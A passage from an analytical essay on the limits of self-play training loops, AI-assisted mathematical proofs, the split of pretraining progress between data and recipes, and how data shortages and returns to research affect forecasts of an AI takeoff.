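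The G-Zero experiment lasted two rounds. One model's average across tests of chat, following instructions and competition mathematics rose from 33.95 to 34.96 and then to 35.43. Another model's average rose from 42.77 to 43.08 and then to 43.90. The first model's mathematics score rose by about three points in the first round and not at all in the second. These gains are small, but R-Zero lowered the first model's average on the same tests to 32.59. It improved that model's mathematics more than G-Zero did, but made it worse at following instructions.

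| System | Source of feedback | Main result | How long the gains lasted | What ended them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | Python runs the programs | 40.2 to 50.4 (7-billion-parameter code model) | Past 200 steps for the two larger models | The smallest model levelled off |
| R-Zero | The solver's most common answer | +6.49 in mathematics, +7.54 in general reasoning (4 billion) | Three or four rounds | Accuracy of the voted answers fell from 79% to 63% |
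| SPICE | Answers taken from 20,000 documents | 35.8 to 44.9 (4 billion) | All 640 steps | The planned training ended |
| G-Zero | Change in the model's own response after a hint | 33.95 to 35.43 (8 billion) | Two rounds, but one in mathematics | The experiment ended |

The rows can't be used to rank the systems, because they use different models and tests and a round contains many training steps. Liu, Jin and colleagues made a fairer comparison by running three of the systems on the same models. The 4-billion-parameter model started at 35.8 and reached 39.5 with R-Zero, 40.7 with Absolute Zero and 44.9 with SPICE. It reached 43.0 when a fixed 32-billion-parameter model wrote the questions, so questions from a small model with documents to read improved the score more than questions from a model eight times its size without them. The researchers ran the rival methods themselves, which may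 have favoured their own method, SPICE.

The rule for rewarding the proposer accounted for part of the difference. Absolute Zero gives a higher reward the more often the solver fails, as long as it succeeds at least once. A problem solved once in eight attempts gets 0.875, and one solved half the time gets 0.5. SPICE gives the first about 0.37 and the second 1. When Liu, Jin and colleagues used Absolute Zero's rule in SPICE, their own system, its score dropped from 44.9 to 40.7. One likely reason is that a question the solver almost always fails may have a wrong answer key, which doesn't happen when Python computes the answer.

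### Why the gains run out

Three studies from 2026 examine the limits of such loops. In one, Liu, Qi and colleagues argue that self-play lasts only while it keeps producing structure the model can learn. They measured that structure in problems from a loop like Absolute Zero's. Stronger proposers wrote problems with more learnable structure, and problems that required writing a program had much more of it than those that required predicting an input or an output. But over repeated rounds of self-play, the amount fluctuated widely instead of rising. The solver got worse and the proposer's problems became less varied, even though Python still checked every answer.

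A perfect verifier is therefore not enough if the proposer stops producing new questions. Liu, Qi and colleagues recommend improving the proposer and verifier along with the solver, increasing the model's capacity, and having the system search for outside material. They doubt that adding a fixed corpus would solve the problem, because the model would end up training repeatedly on the same documents. But they accept, citing SPICE, that an unchanging document can support new and harder questions. The experiments were small, and few researchers have tested the measure they used, so the results are better evidence that such loops can stall than that they must.

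Qi and colleagues used puzzles with known solutions to compare a model's own verdicts with the true answers. The difference was clearest on the hardest puzzles, which involve six to eight people who each always lie or always tell the truth. The 4-billion-parameter model solved 10.3% of these before training. It solved 17.5% after one round of training on its own verdicts, 20.3% after two and 19.7% after three. When the second round used the true answers instead, it solved 30.2%. Moving from easy to harder puzzles made little difference to the overall result, which was 44.8% compared with 44.1% for plain repetition.

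Weak models barely benefited. One with 1 billion parameters went from 7.8% to 8.4% overall. Qi and colleagues estimate that a model needs to solve about 30% of these puzzles before its verdicts help more than they mislead. Gains on ordinary reasoning tests were modest, and training sometimes made the models worse.

Yu and colleagues looked at tasks without a definite answer, where another model usually acts as judge. They tested nine judges on 150 comparisons in which length, formatting or a confident tone could mislead them. Without a rubric (explicit criteria for the comparison), the judges preferred the better answer between 36% and 54% of the time on average, when guessing would give 50%. With one, they did so between 64% and 84% of the time. A loop that trained on the verdicts given without a rubric would mostly learn to write longer, tidier and more confident answers. But a person or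 system has to write a good rubric for each kind of task. Yu and colleagues also found that most self-play research still concentrates on fields where answers can be checked.

*Skill Self-Play* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a trade-off between variety and reliable checking. Running code gives dependable scores but only for a narrow range of problems, while freely invented problems are more varied but harder to score reliably. The system therefore keeps a library of "skills", each containing instructions and examples for one type of problem and a program that checks whether a new problem is sound. During training, it revises these skills, discards old ones and adds new ones. It improved models by up to 42.9 points on the use of software tools and 12.0 on logic puzzles, while a version without the library produced no valid puzzles. But software tools and logic puzzles are also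 checkable, so the library widened the range of problems only within the fields where self-play already worked.

Another remedy is to add a small amount of human data. R-Few, the system in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025), gives R-Zero's proposer a few human-written examples and trains the solver on a mixture of human and synthetic problems. A closed system could do the same if its corpus already contained the human examples, but it couldn't get new ones when those stopped helping.

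### Mathematics as the nearest real case

Mathematics comes closest to giving a language model the kind of reliable feedback that AlphaZero got from the rules of chess. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows, so it is as accurate on hard theorems as on easy ones.

Schaul's example of a closed system that improves itself contains an agent, a proof checker, a list of theorems and conjectures, and a second, initially empty list for lemmas. The agent earns one point for each new verified proof of a statement on the first list. It can also formulate lemmas, which earn nothing but may make later proofs shorter. Over time, it might learn to break theorems into parts, write reusable lemmas, and prove a growing share of the list. The example ends when the agent proves the Riemann hypothesis and an outside observer switches the system off.

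Schaul's agent can't raise its score by proving trivial lemmas, whereas an agent that earned points for any true statement could prove that 2 + 2 = 4, then that 3 + 3 = 6, and go on forever. But Schaul's agent depends on whoever wrote the first list. If that list jumped from school algebra to the Riemann hypothesis, the agent would soon run out of points to earn. Schaul also warns that mathematics avoids most of the difficulty of getting good feedback, so it doesn't fully represent the kind of self-improvement he has in mind.

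AlphaProof is the real system most like his example. It got better at proving by training on the proofs it found. People still supplied the first 100,000 or so proofs, and DeepMind reported in 2024 that people had also translated that year's Olympiad problems into formal language by hand. The system took up to three days to solve some of them.

In 2026 the problems became much harder. The Riemann hypothesis is the 1859 conjecture that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on a single line, and it implies a tight limit on how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how a staff member asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt it in August. Claude didn't succeed, but it proved that at least 67.2% of the zeros lie on the line, up from 41.6%. It drew on decades of research by mathematicians.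 Two Anthropic mathematicians checked its paper, and Claude also produced a proof that a computer could check.

In October, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the solutions to hard problems, and a version of the proof for Lean. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction. If so, its central idea was not in the corpus, though everything that idea rests on may have been. That month, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that an AI had proved a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis and that human experts had been able to understand the proof.

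On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarises his account. Alpöge started the search in a simpler setting, then steered it towards another where he might be able to combine two ideas. Claude supplied a key idea for a late part of the argument. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean code. The organisations behind Lean and its main mathematical library endorsed the proof the next day.

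The event that Schaul imagined in 2024 has therefore happened, but not in a closed system. Schaul's imagined agent worked alone, whereas Alpöge chose directions during Claude's search. That guidance was information from outside the system, and nobody knows how long Claude would have needed without it. Claude had also been trained on a great deal of human mathematics. But nobody had to observe anything new about the world. The hypothesis already followed from the axioms of mathematics, though for 167 years nobody had worked out the reasoning.

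Even here, people had to do some of the checking. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, explains that Lean checks whether each step follows from the definitions and earlier results, but experts still have to check that the theorem in the code is the intended one. If somebody had defined the function wrongly, Lean would have accepted a valid proof of a different statement. Checking the statement takes far less work than reading 17 million lines, since statements are usually much shorter than proofs, but a closed system would have to do it without human help.

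### Proving a theorem and becoming a better learner

Proving a theorem does not change a model's weights, but the result can help with later work. The model can cite the theorem and its lemmas in new proofs, as Schaul's agent does, or developers can train the next model on the proof. Citing the theorem adds to the model's tools, and training on the proof may add to the next model's skill, but neither necessarily changes how efficiently a model learns.

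AlphaZero is the clearest example of this difference. It went from random moves to superhuman play while its learning algorithm stayed as its designers wrote it. If it had switched from chess to Go, it would have started again from random weights and learned no faster than before. Training on its own proofs likewise made AlphaProof more capable. Absolute Zero's proposer does get better at choosing what the solver should practise, which is a small part of learning how to learn, but people wrote the rule that rewards it.

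The form of a proof also affects what anyone can learn from it. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop". People could extract a method from the proof of the weaker hypothesis, but they can't yet do so from this one. A model might be able to, since it can train on every line, but the code may contain a few powerful ideas among millions of routine steps, and Lean's check doesn't distinguish between them.

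An experiment could test whether training on the new proofs makes a model better at learning. Researchers would train one copy of a model on the new proofs and another on an equal amount of older mathematics. Both copies would then study a branch of mathematics that neither had seen, using the same textbook and the same amount of computation. If the first copy solved more problems in that branch, it would have learned something general from the proofs. To show recursive gain, that copy would also have to produce proofs that helped its successor at least as much, for the same amount of work.

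### How far self-play escapes the limits of a log

A log contains a limited number of records of each action, but the rules of a game determine the result of any move in any position, including moves nobody has ever played. Exact rules are therefore a complete simulator. The learner can run it any number of times and gather the most evidence about the situations its current policy leads to.

A simulator learned from data lacks this property, because it may be wrong wherever the data were thin. Answers chosen by vote and a model's response to its own hints have a similar weakness. Like AlphaZero, a system that uses any of these gets feedback on new attempts, but the feedback comes from what the model has already learned and becomes less reliable further from its training data.

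The systems in the table fall between these two cases. Python is a complete simulator of what a program does, and Lean is a complete simulator of what follows from a set of axioms. A document is a reliable record of a few facts. The model can write many questions about it, but the document can't supply an answer that it neither states nor implies. Self-play thus removes the limits of a log wherever somebody can write down the rules that determine success, which nobody has done for treating a disease or running a company.

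A system with exact rules still has to search for a solution. AlphaZero chose among a few dozen moves at each turn, and its games always reached a result. A model looking for a proof may make thousands of choices without completing one. There is then nothing to reward, so the loop can stall even with a perfect verifier. Good lemmas and problems that gradually get harder make success more likely, which is why the proposer matters so much.

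Evidence from outside the checkable fields could change this picture. Researchers could freeze a corpus on a certain date and let a model set and judge its own problems in medicine, business and politics for ten or twenty rounds. They would test each version on later outcomes, such as clinical trial results or the sales of new products, and never pass the scores back. For comparison, they would let the original model use the same amount of computation to think longer about each question. If the trained versions kept improving well after the third or fourth round and stayed ahead of the original, the model's own feedback would be tracking real outcomes in fields where no rules define success.

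That result would seriously weaken Reed's claim that a closed system can't score its own work on most valuable tasks. The scores would still reach a ceiling, because some outcomes depend on facts that aren't in the corpus or on choices people haven't made. Of the four systems, G-Zero comes closest to such a test, since most of its practice was on advice, writing and other tasks without an answer key. It gained 1 to 1.5 points over two rounds.

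## How much progress has come from data and how much from better learning

AI companies have never had to work from a fixed corpus. While their researchers improved learning algorithms, they also collected more text and got better at choosing it, so past AI progress includes both gains that would have been possible with a fixed corpus and gains that wouldn't. The larger the share that came from better data, the more progress a fixed corpus would have prevented.

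### Old recipes with new text

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, ran an experiment to separate the effect of data from that of better learning. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a public text corpus and a public model recipe (the network's layout, the rule for adjusting its weights and the training settings). The 2019 recipe came from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and the 2019 corpus was OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025 the recipe came from OLMo 2, an open model, and corpora such as UltraFineWeb drew on scrapes of the whole internet, filtered by a classifier trained to predict which pages would improve a model.

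Patel and Han then trained new models on combinations of these, such as an old recipe with a new corpus, using up to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations per model. They compared the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions, because comparing loss on one fixed text would have favored a corpus that happened to resemble that text. Benchmark scores are noisier than loss, so they trained several copies from different random starting points.

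At the largest budget, newer corpora made training 12.0 times as efficient and newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. A gain of 12 means a model reaches the same score with a twelfth of the computation. Patel and Han describe the data gain as 3.24 times the recipe gain, but efficiency gains multiply, so this ratio overstates the difference. Together, the two made training about 44 times as efficient. On a logarithmic scale, where multiplied gains add up, data accounts for about two-thirds of that improvement and recipes for one-third.

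The two kinds of gain were mostly independent. At a budget about a third as large, adding one number for the recipe and one for the corpus explained 88% of the variation in scores. A newer recipe therefore helped about as much with an old corpus as with a new one, which makes it possible to estimate what would have happened if everyone had kept using the 2019 corpus:

| What changed from 2019 to 2025 | Efficiency gain over six years | Gain per year | Time to double |
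|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes and corpora | 44 times | 1.9 times | 13 months |
| Corpora only | 12.0 times | 1.5 times | 20 months |
| Recipes only | 3.7 times | 1.2 times | 38 months |

By these figures, progress would have been about a third as fast with a frozen corpus. This is some of the most direct evidence on the question, but the estimate could be too high or too low.

### What counts as a gain from data

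A closed system might keep much of the twelvefold gain, because better selection of existing text counts as a data improvement in this experiment. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token, and a fixed compute budget produces the best model at about 20 tokens per weight. A budget of 10¹⁹ operations is then enough to train a model with about 290 million weights on slightly under 6 billion tokens of text. The 2019 corpus already contained more than that, so at this scale the later corpora probably helped because their text was better rather than because they had more of it.

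How much a closed system could gain from selecting better data depends on whether the corpus was fixed before or after people filtered it. With a raw scrape of the web, the system could train small models on different selections and keep the selection that worked best. That is degree 4, where the system may run experiments on learners. Patel and Han cite the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who noted that many past improvements in corpora look like something automated researchers could find by such tests. If the fixed corpus were OpenWebText, people would already have done most of the selecting, and the system couldn't reach better pages elsewhere on the web. Even with a raw scrape, selection stops helping once the system is using the best text available.

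Some of the data gain may also be specific to the benchmarks, because a filter that favours pages which raise benchmark scores may select text that resembles the benchmarks. OLMES consists mostly of multiple-choice questions, so the experiment can't show whether the same pages would help as much with writing a long program or planning an experiment.

The small scale probably exaggerates the importance of data. A small model has little capacity, and poor text uses up some of what it needs for other things. Patel and Han think large models may do better with as much text as possible, including a lot of poor text, because they have capacity to spare and training can separate the useful parts from the noise.

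Comparisons of small training runs understate how much better recipes contributed. According to Patel and Han, a lot of research on models went into making larger training runs possible. Large runs can fail because the weight updates grow out of control or vanish, because the chips run out of memory, or because training becomes too slow. A technique that prevents these failures shows little benefit in a comparison at 10¹⁹ operations, where they are less of a problem.

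However, a closed system would benefit less from such techniques than AI companies did, because the companies used them to train far larger models on far more text. With a fixed corpus, a larger training run means a larger model, more passes through the same text, or more computation used on synthetic data, and the first two have diminishing returns.

### When text is scarcer than computation

Most training recipes were developed when computation was scarcer than data, so they aim to get the most out of each operation. A closed system may have years of computing time but no new text, so the relevant measure is how low the loss can go when computation is plentiful.

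The simplest way to use spare computation is to train on the corpus again. Up to about four passes are nearly as good as training on new text, but the returns then fall quickly, and by about forty passes another one adds almost nothing. Eventually the model overfits, memorising particular passages and getting worse at predicting unseen text even as its loss on the training text falls. Strict filtering makes this problem worse because it leaves less text to train on. Patel and Han cite evidence that dozens of passes through a heavily filtered corpus produce a worse model than training on a larger corpus of lower average quality. A closed system should therefore filter less strictly as its computing budget grows.

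Regularisation delays overfitting. A common form penalises large weights, so that training minimises

loss + λ × (the sum of the squared weights)

Memorising one passage takes changes to the weights that don't help anywhere else, while learning a rule of grammar lowers the loss in thousands of places. If the regularisation strength λ is large enough, memorising the passage adds more to the penalty than it takes off the loss, but learning the rule still lowers the total. The model can then have more weights, or read the corpus more times, before it overfits. If λ is too large, the model also fails to learn facts that the corpus mentions only once.

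Ensembling is another way to use spare computation. Researchers train several models on the same text from different random starting weights, then average their predicted probabilities. Suppose one model gives the correct next token a probability of 50% and another gives it 10%. Their losses are 0.69 and 2.30, which average 1.50. The averaged probability is 30%, which has a loss of 1.20. Because the logarithm is concave, the loss of the averaged prediction is never higher than the models' average loss, and it is lower whenever the models give the correct token different probabilities. Researchers can then train a single model to imitate the ensemble, which takes less computation to run. But each added model helps less, because all the models share the mistakes that come from the corpus.

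Even a modest fall in loss can be equivalent to training on much more text. Suppose the part of the loss that more data could remove is proportional to *D*^(−0.3), where *D* is the number of tokens. A method that reduces this part by 20% on the same text is then equivalent to having 2.1 times as much text, since 2.1^(−0.3) is about 0.8. But each method gives this gain only once. The equivalent of another doubling requires another method that works on top of the first, such as training the system on documents it has written from its own corpus, and such methods may get harder to find.

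### OpenAI's loss record

Patel and Han's experiment ends in 2025 and covers only public recipes. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's own record of pretraining loss. He argues that the intelligence of AI models comes mainly from training a predictor on a very large corpus, and that most other methods only harness it.

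OpenAI has tested 13 models since GPT-3.5 (2022) on the same code from its own codebase, which it had kept out of their training data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to the results. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen at about 0.156 a year since, 7.1 times as fast. In relative terms, the probability that a model gave to the correct next token rose by about 2% a year at the earlier rate and rises by about 17% a year at the new one. The speed-up depends on how one fits the trend, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as roughly four to ten times.

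OpenAI kept the test set the same but did not control for training data, so the comparison doesn't show how much a model can improve from a fixed corpus. A newer model could have a lower loss because it learned more from each text, had more or better text, or trained on a larger share of code. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, mentions the share of code in the training data as one of the dull but useful details that may bring further gains. On a test made entirely of code, raising that share could lower the loss without improving the learning algorithm.

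Raschka also asks for the same chart with training computation instead of dates on the horizontal axis. This would show whether newer models get a lower loss from the same computation or only use more of it. It would not separate the effect of better data from that of better learning.

### Why the loss began to fall faster

In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong commenter gw (2026) offers an explanation that doesn't require a sudden improvement in learning. By this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Once OpenAI had solved its problems, gw suggests, it could apply the accumulated research and then train a series of larger models with unused computing capacity. The commenter doesn't claim to know that this happened, but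 thinks any other explanation should have to be better than this one.

By a rough calculation, a backlog could explain part of the change. If the faster fall lasted nine months, the loss would have fallen by 0.117 in that time and by 0.044 in the two years before. Averaged over the whole period, that is about 0.06 a year. This is still more than twice the earlier rate of 0.022 a year, though the earlier rate is low because it includes the two slow years. Larger models could account for some or all of the remaining difference.

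Some evidence suggests that model size mattered. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model, which had about the same loss as the later GPT-5.5. OpenAI had therefore already reached that loss, apparently by building a bigger model, before the steep part of METR's line.

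The shape of the curve could also be partly a measurement artefact, as the philosopher Toby Ord suspects. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the figures may not correct for this. Suppose a file has 100 tokens with an average loss of 0.50, for a total of 50. If a new tokenizer cuts the same file into 90 longer tokens, a model that predicts the file equally well will have an average loss of 0.56. Such a change could have hidden real progress in 2024 and made the first line too flat. It couldn't have caused the steep fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

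*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 4 December 2026, provides a partial check by giving Anthropic's own loss curve. Techkoll reports METR's view that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly. The change is less clear partly because Anthropic's loss kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was relatively flat. This difference fits the idea that OpenAI had its own backlog, since a delay inside one company should not flatten another company's curve. But a backlog at OpenAI can't explain the apparent speed-up at Anthropic. The two companies used different test data, so their curves can't show which has the better predictor, and Anthropic's training corpus was no more fixed than OpenAI's.

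These explanations are compatible, and some of the acceleration may also have come from AI systems helping with the research. The loss curves alone aren't enough to determine how much each contributed.

### Progress that the loss does not measure

Pretraining loss also doesn't measure gains from reinforcement learning, which has produced much of the recent progress. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models that predicted text about equally well after pretraining. GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149, and reinforcement learning accounted for much of the difference. Patel and Han's split between recipes and corpora doesn't cover this progress either.

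Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) studied four measures of capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. A separate trend for reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before answering, usually fit the data best. These models started from a higher level and then improved about two to three times as fast as the others. Their arrival coincided with heavier use of reinforcement learning and more computation per answer, so the study can't show which of these mattered most. The three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where software can check answers. The fourth, which allowed only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

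This is more encouraging for a closed system than the twelvefold gain from data, because a system at degree 3 could use program tests and proof checkers to keep training without any new text. But AI companies also paid people to build practice environments, which bring new information into training much as new documents do. Better learning therefore can't account for the whole jump from GPT-4o to o3, even though the pretraining loss stayed about the same.

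The reverse happened in 2026, when OpenAI's loss fell much faster but two broad indices of capability showed no matching change in trend. According to Techkoll, three METR researchers suggested on 5 December that models also differ in how well they use a long answer to work through a problem. OpenAI may have made most of its earlier progress in that skill and more of its recent progress in prediction, so that overall capability rose steadily. METR published this as a tentative note, with less review than its research reports. If it is right, we can't infer a gain in ability directly from a fall in loss, whether the fall came from data or from better learning.

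### Measuring progress on a frozen corpus

Patel and Han's experiment includes a small version of the test that would settle this question. It measures progress on fixed data by keeping the 2019 corpus and changing only the recipe. But at 10¹⁹ operations, computation was probably scarcer than text, so the result mainly shows how much sooner a newer recipe reaches a given score. It doesn't show whether a model trained with that recipe would eventually learn more from the same text.

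To separate the contributions of data and better learning, researchers could freeze a raw corpus before any filtering and set part of it aside for testing. They would train models on the rest with each year's training recipe, increasing computation until it stopped helping. They would measure loss per character so that a change of tokenizer couldn't distort the comparison. Any model that selected or rewrote text would have to learn from the same corpus, and separate runs with and without selection would show how much of the gain came from curation.

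If the newest recipe needed only a tenth of the corpus to match the 2019 recipe trained on all of it, learning would have become ten times as data-efficient. If the newer recipe also levelled off at a lower loss when both were trained on the whole corpus, it would have extracted more from the text. If both levelled off at the same loss, the newer one would only have saved computation. Even this test would somewhat overstate what a closed system could achieve, because the people who designed the newer recipes had tried them out on newer data.

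The loss curves don't meet these conditions, and capability indices such as Epoch AI's place no limit on what a model has read. The NanoGPT speedrun comes closer to meeting them. Since May 2024, entrants have competed to train a small GPT-2 model with 124 million weights on a fixed dataset to a set loss in the shortest time. Because the contest rewards speed, a method that learned more from each token but took ten times as long would lose, and so would an ensemble of fifty models. A contest that measured what a closed system needs would give entrants a small fixed corpus and as much computation as they liked, and rank them by their loss on unseen text.

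## What this implies for the speed of an AI takeoff

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from matching people at most intellectual work to far surpassing them. A fast takeoff would last months or a few years, and a slow one would last decades. Most forecasts of a fast takeoff depend on a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and improve AI software faster and faster on a roughly fixed stock of chips.

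Such a loop would get little new data from outside, but every training run would be an experiment (degree 4). Unlike the passive agents in the Atari experiments, an automated researcher that overrates a new training recipe finds out when the run ends. The failures of learning from a fixed log are therefore weak evidence that AI can't improve learning algorithms inside a data centre, but stronger evidence that it can't learn there about patients, customers or factories that its corpus doesn't describe.

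### Where data would run short

In his September 2026 essay for Forethought, Tom Davidson tried to work out how much a lack of data would slow this process. He distinguishes three things a company's data may lack: quantity (more of the same kind of data), quality (the same skills at a higher standard) and coverage (skills missing from the data). A company with thousands of finished financial spreadsheets but no record of how an analyst builds one lacks coverage.

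Davidson expects three phases of progress. First, AI companies keep scaling up until AI matches people at AI research. Then the software intelligence explosion happens, and after that AI learns the other jobs in the economy. The explosion starts when a company would make about as much progress with only its AIs as with only its human researchers. He guesses that by then people and AIs together might make ten times as much progress as people alone, because each is strong where the other is weak.

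A lack of suitable training data could significantly delay the first phase. Companies have plenty of code to train on but little data that demonstrates good research judgement, and what models learn through reinforcement learning still transfers poorly to new tasks. If that continues, companies may have to record researchers' screens or build practice environments for most of the research workflow.

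Davidson expects two main data problems during the explosion itself. One is the "human-quality ceiling", roughly the level of the best data that people can easily supply, such as an expert's step-by-step demonstration of how to design an experiment. So far, companies have improved their data by removing examples far below this ceiling and paying experts for more examples close to it. Above the ceiling there is no data to collect, so AI systems would have to produce it. They could think about a problem for a long time and train their successors on the result, or write problems whose answers are easier to check than to find. Davidson thinks this would work but would be harder than collecting data from people. He adds that data in many fields has been approaching the ceiling for some time, so if progress in those fields hasn't slowed, the effect is probably small.

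The other problem is the paradigm tax, the effort of teaching a model a technique that nobody has written tutorials about. Davidson expects AI to match human researchers at first through speed, numbers and knowledge, while still needing far more examples than a person to learn anything new. Its own discoveries could then make human-written material outdated, and it might fall back below human level. A company could avoid the tax by not adopting a new technique, but that would slow progress too. The problem would disappear once AI learned new concepts from as few examples as people do, which Davidson expects late in the explosion.

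Davidson expects these problems to make the explosion at most about twice as long. Even then, the takeoff would be fast, because the explosion he imagines fits many years of progress into a single year.

Davidson guesses that in competitive industries AI would then learn to automate most work within a year. His biggest doubt is whether companies would share their data, since their knowledge of their own business often protects them from competitors. An AI company could pay more for the data than the business expects to earn, or train a model that only that business may use. Once one company in an industry had agreed, its rivals would find it hard to refuse. Davidson accepts that distrust, resistance from employees and legal barriers could still prevent such deals.

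A year seems too short for an AI system to learn work whose results take longer than that to appear. A lender, for example, may wait years to learn whether a loan was sound. If people record their work for four months, the recordings won't show what happened in the fifth, no matter how many people take part. Old records help if conditions haven't changed, and a sample-efficient learner needs fewer results, but it can't make new results arrive sooner.

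### A constant handicap and a growing one

Davidson's central argument is that a lack of data handicaps every stage of the explosion about equally. Each step then takes longer, but if each would have been shorter than the one before, it still will be. Suppose the first step takes 12 months and every later step takes 80% as long as the previous one. The total is

12 + 9.6 + 7.7 + … = 12 / (1 − 0.8) = 60 months

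If the handicap makes every step 1.5 times as long, the total is 18 / (1 − 0.8) = 90 months, and progress still accelerates. But if the handicap grows by a factor of 1.3 with each step, the ratio between the lengths of successive steps becomes 0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04. Each step then takes 4% longer than the last, so progress no longer accelerates.

| Handicap | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 10 | Total for all steps |
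|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 9.6 | 7.7 | 1.6 | 60 months |
| Always 1.5 times | 18 months | 14.4 | 11.5 | 2.4 | 90 months |
| Grows 1.3 times a step | 12 months | 12.5 | 13.0 | 17.1 | No limit |

The claim is therefore right for a constant handicap, and in this example it even survives one that grows by less than 25% a step. At 10% growth, the steps still get shorter and the total is 100 months. (The totals assume that steps can become arbitrarily short, although in reality training runs take time.)

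Davidson reasons that losing human data makes it harder to get from human-level AI to something better, and makes the next step harder by about the same amount. This assumes that whatever replaces the human data works as well on hard problems as on easy ones. Whether it does depends on the verifier. A proof checker is just as accurate on hard theorems, but the answers R-Zero chose by vote became less reliable as its questions got harder, so the lack of human data hindered it more.

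AI research includes both kinds of work. A training run measures a model's loss equally well whether the idea behind the model is simple or deep, but no such check exists for choosing which problem to work on or judging whether a benchmark still measures anything useful. The evidence therefore favours a roughly constant handicap for improvements that a training run can measure, and a growing one for those that depend on the system's own judgement. If progress needs both, the growing handicap will eventually matter more, unless AI's research judgement improves quickly enough to keep up. Nobody has measured whether that handicap grows by more or less than the critical 25%, a figure specific to the example.

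### Returns to research and limited computing

Whether steps would get shorter even without a handicap depends on how much progress more research produces. Forecasters express this as a returns parameter, *r*. Software efficiency is the capability obtained from a given amount of computing, and doubling all the research done so far multiplies it by 2^*r*. With *r* = 1, efficiency doubles, and with *r* = 2, it quadruples.

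On a fixed stock of chips, twice the software efficiency means roughly twice as many AI researchers. But ideas get harder to find, and each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the last. The time for each doubling, compared with the one before, is therefore

2^(1/*r*) / 2

If *r* is 1.5, each doubling needs 1.59 times as much research as the last, but there are twice as many researchers to do it, so it takes 79% as long, close to the 80% in the example above. If *r* is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time. If *r* is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last and there is no explosion.

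This calculation leaves out the chips that researchers need for experiments. Suppose the two combine as

research output = labour^(1/3) × computing^(2/3)

Doubling the labour while computing stays fixed then raises research output by only 26%. With *r* = 1.5, the next doubling needs 59% more research, so it takes about 26% longer than the last. The fixed computing effectively cuts *r* by two-thirds, to 0.5. Under this formula, progress would accelerate only if *r* exceeded 3. The two-thirds weight on computing is a rough guess, but AI companies do spend heavily on computing for research.

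The usual reply is that better software reduces the computing each experiment needs. If a small training run needs half as much computing, the same chips can do twice as many. Better researchers can also choose more informative experiments. However, doing more small runs doesn't help with questions that only a very large run can answer. The formula could also overestimate progress, because it lets extra labour raise output indefinitely, even if every idea has to wait for the same slow experiment.

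Forethought also notes that some new algorithms work better only when developers use more computing power and data in training. If holding training computing power constant would halve the speed of software progress, *r* would also halve, from 1.5 to 0.75 in this example. Davidson thinks this could very plausibly prevent an explosion, but he counts it as a shortage of computing power, not of data.

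Data may still affect *r*, because forecasters estimate it from past gains in efficiency. In Patel and Han's small-scale experiment, better corpora accounted for about two-thirds of such gains. If a closed system could reproduce none of the gains from better corpora, an estimate of 1.5 would fall to 0.5. The right correction is probably smaller, since a closed system can still select and rewrite text. But even uncorrected estimates of *r* are uncertain enough to fall on either side of 1.

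### Friction inside the laboratory and delays outside it

Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, argued in March 2026 that AI would become central to AI research without causing a takeoff. He expects progress to look more linear than exponential, because more agents and more computing also bring more repetition and waste.

Agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's loss on a test set, but a leading model has to do well on many measures at once. Lambert estimates that over 90% of the difficulty of refining a model after pretraining is in the last 1% to 3% of performance, which developers have to gain without making the model worse at other things. He remembers similar excitement about AutoML, software for designing neural networks automatically, when he was a doctoral student between 2017 and 2022, but it never changed his job.

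Lambert also doubts that thousands of agents can work usefully on one problem. He cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design. If a share *p* of a project can be split among *n* workers and the rest has to be done in sequence, the project speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*n*)

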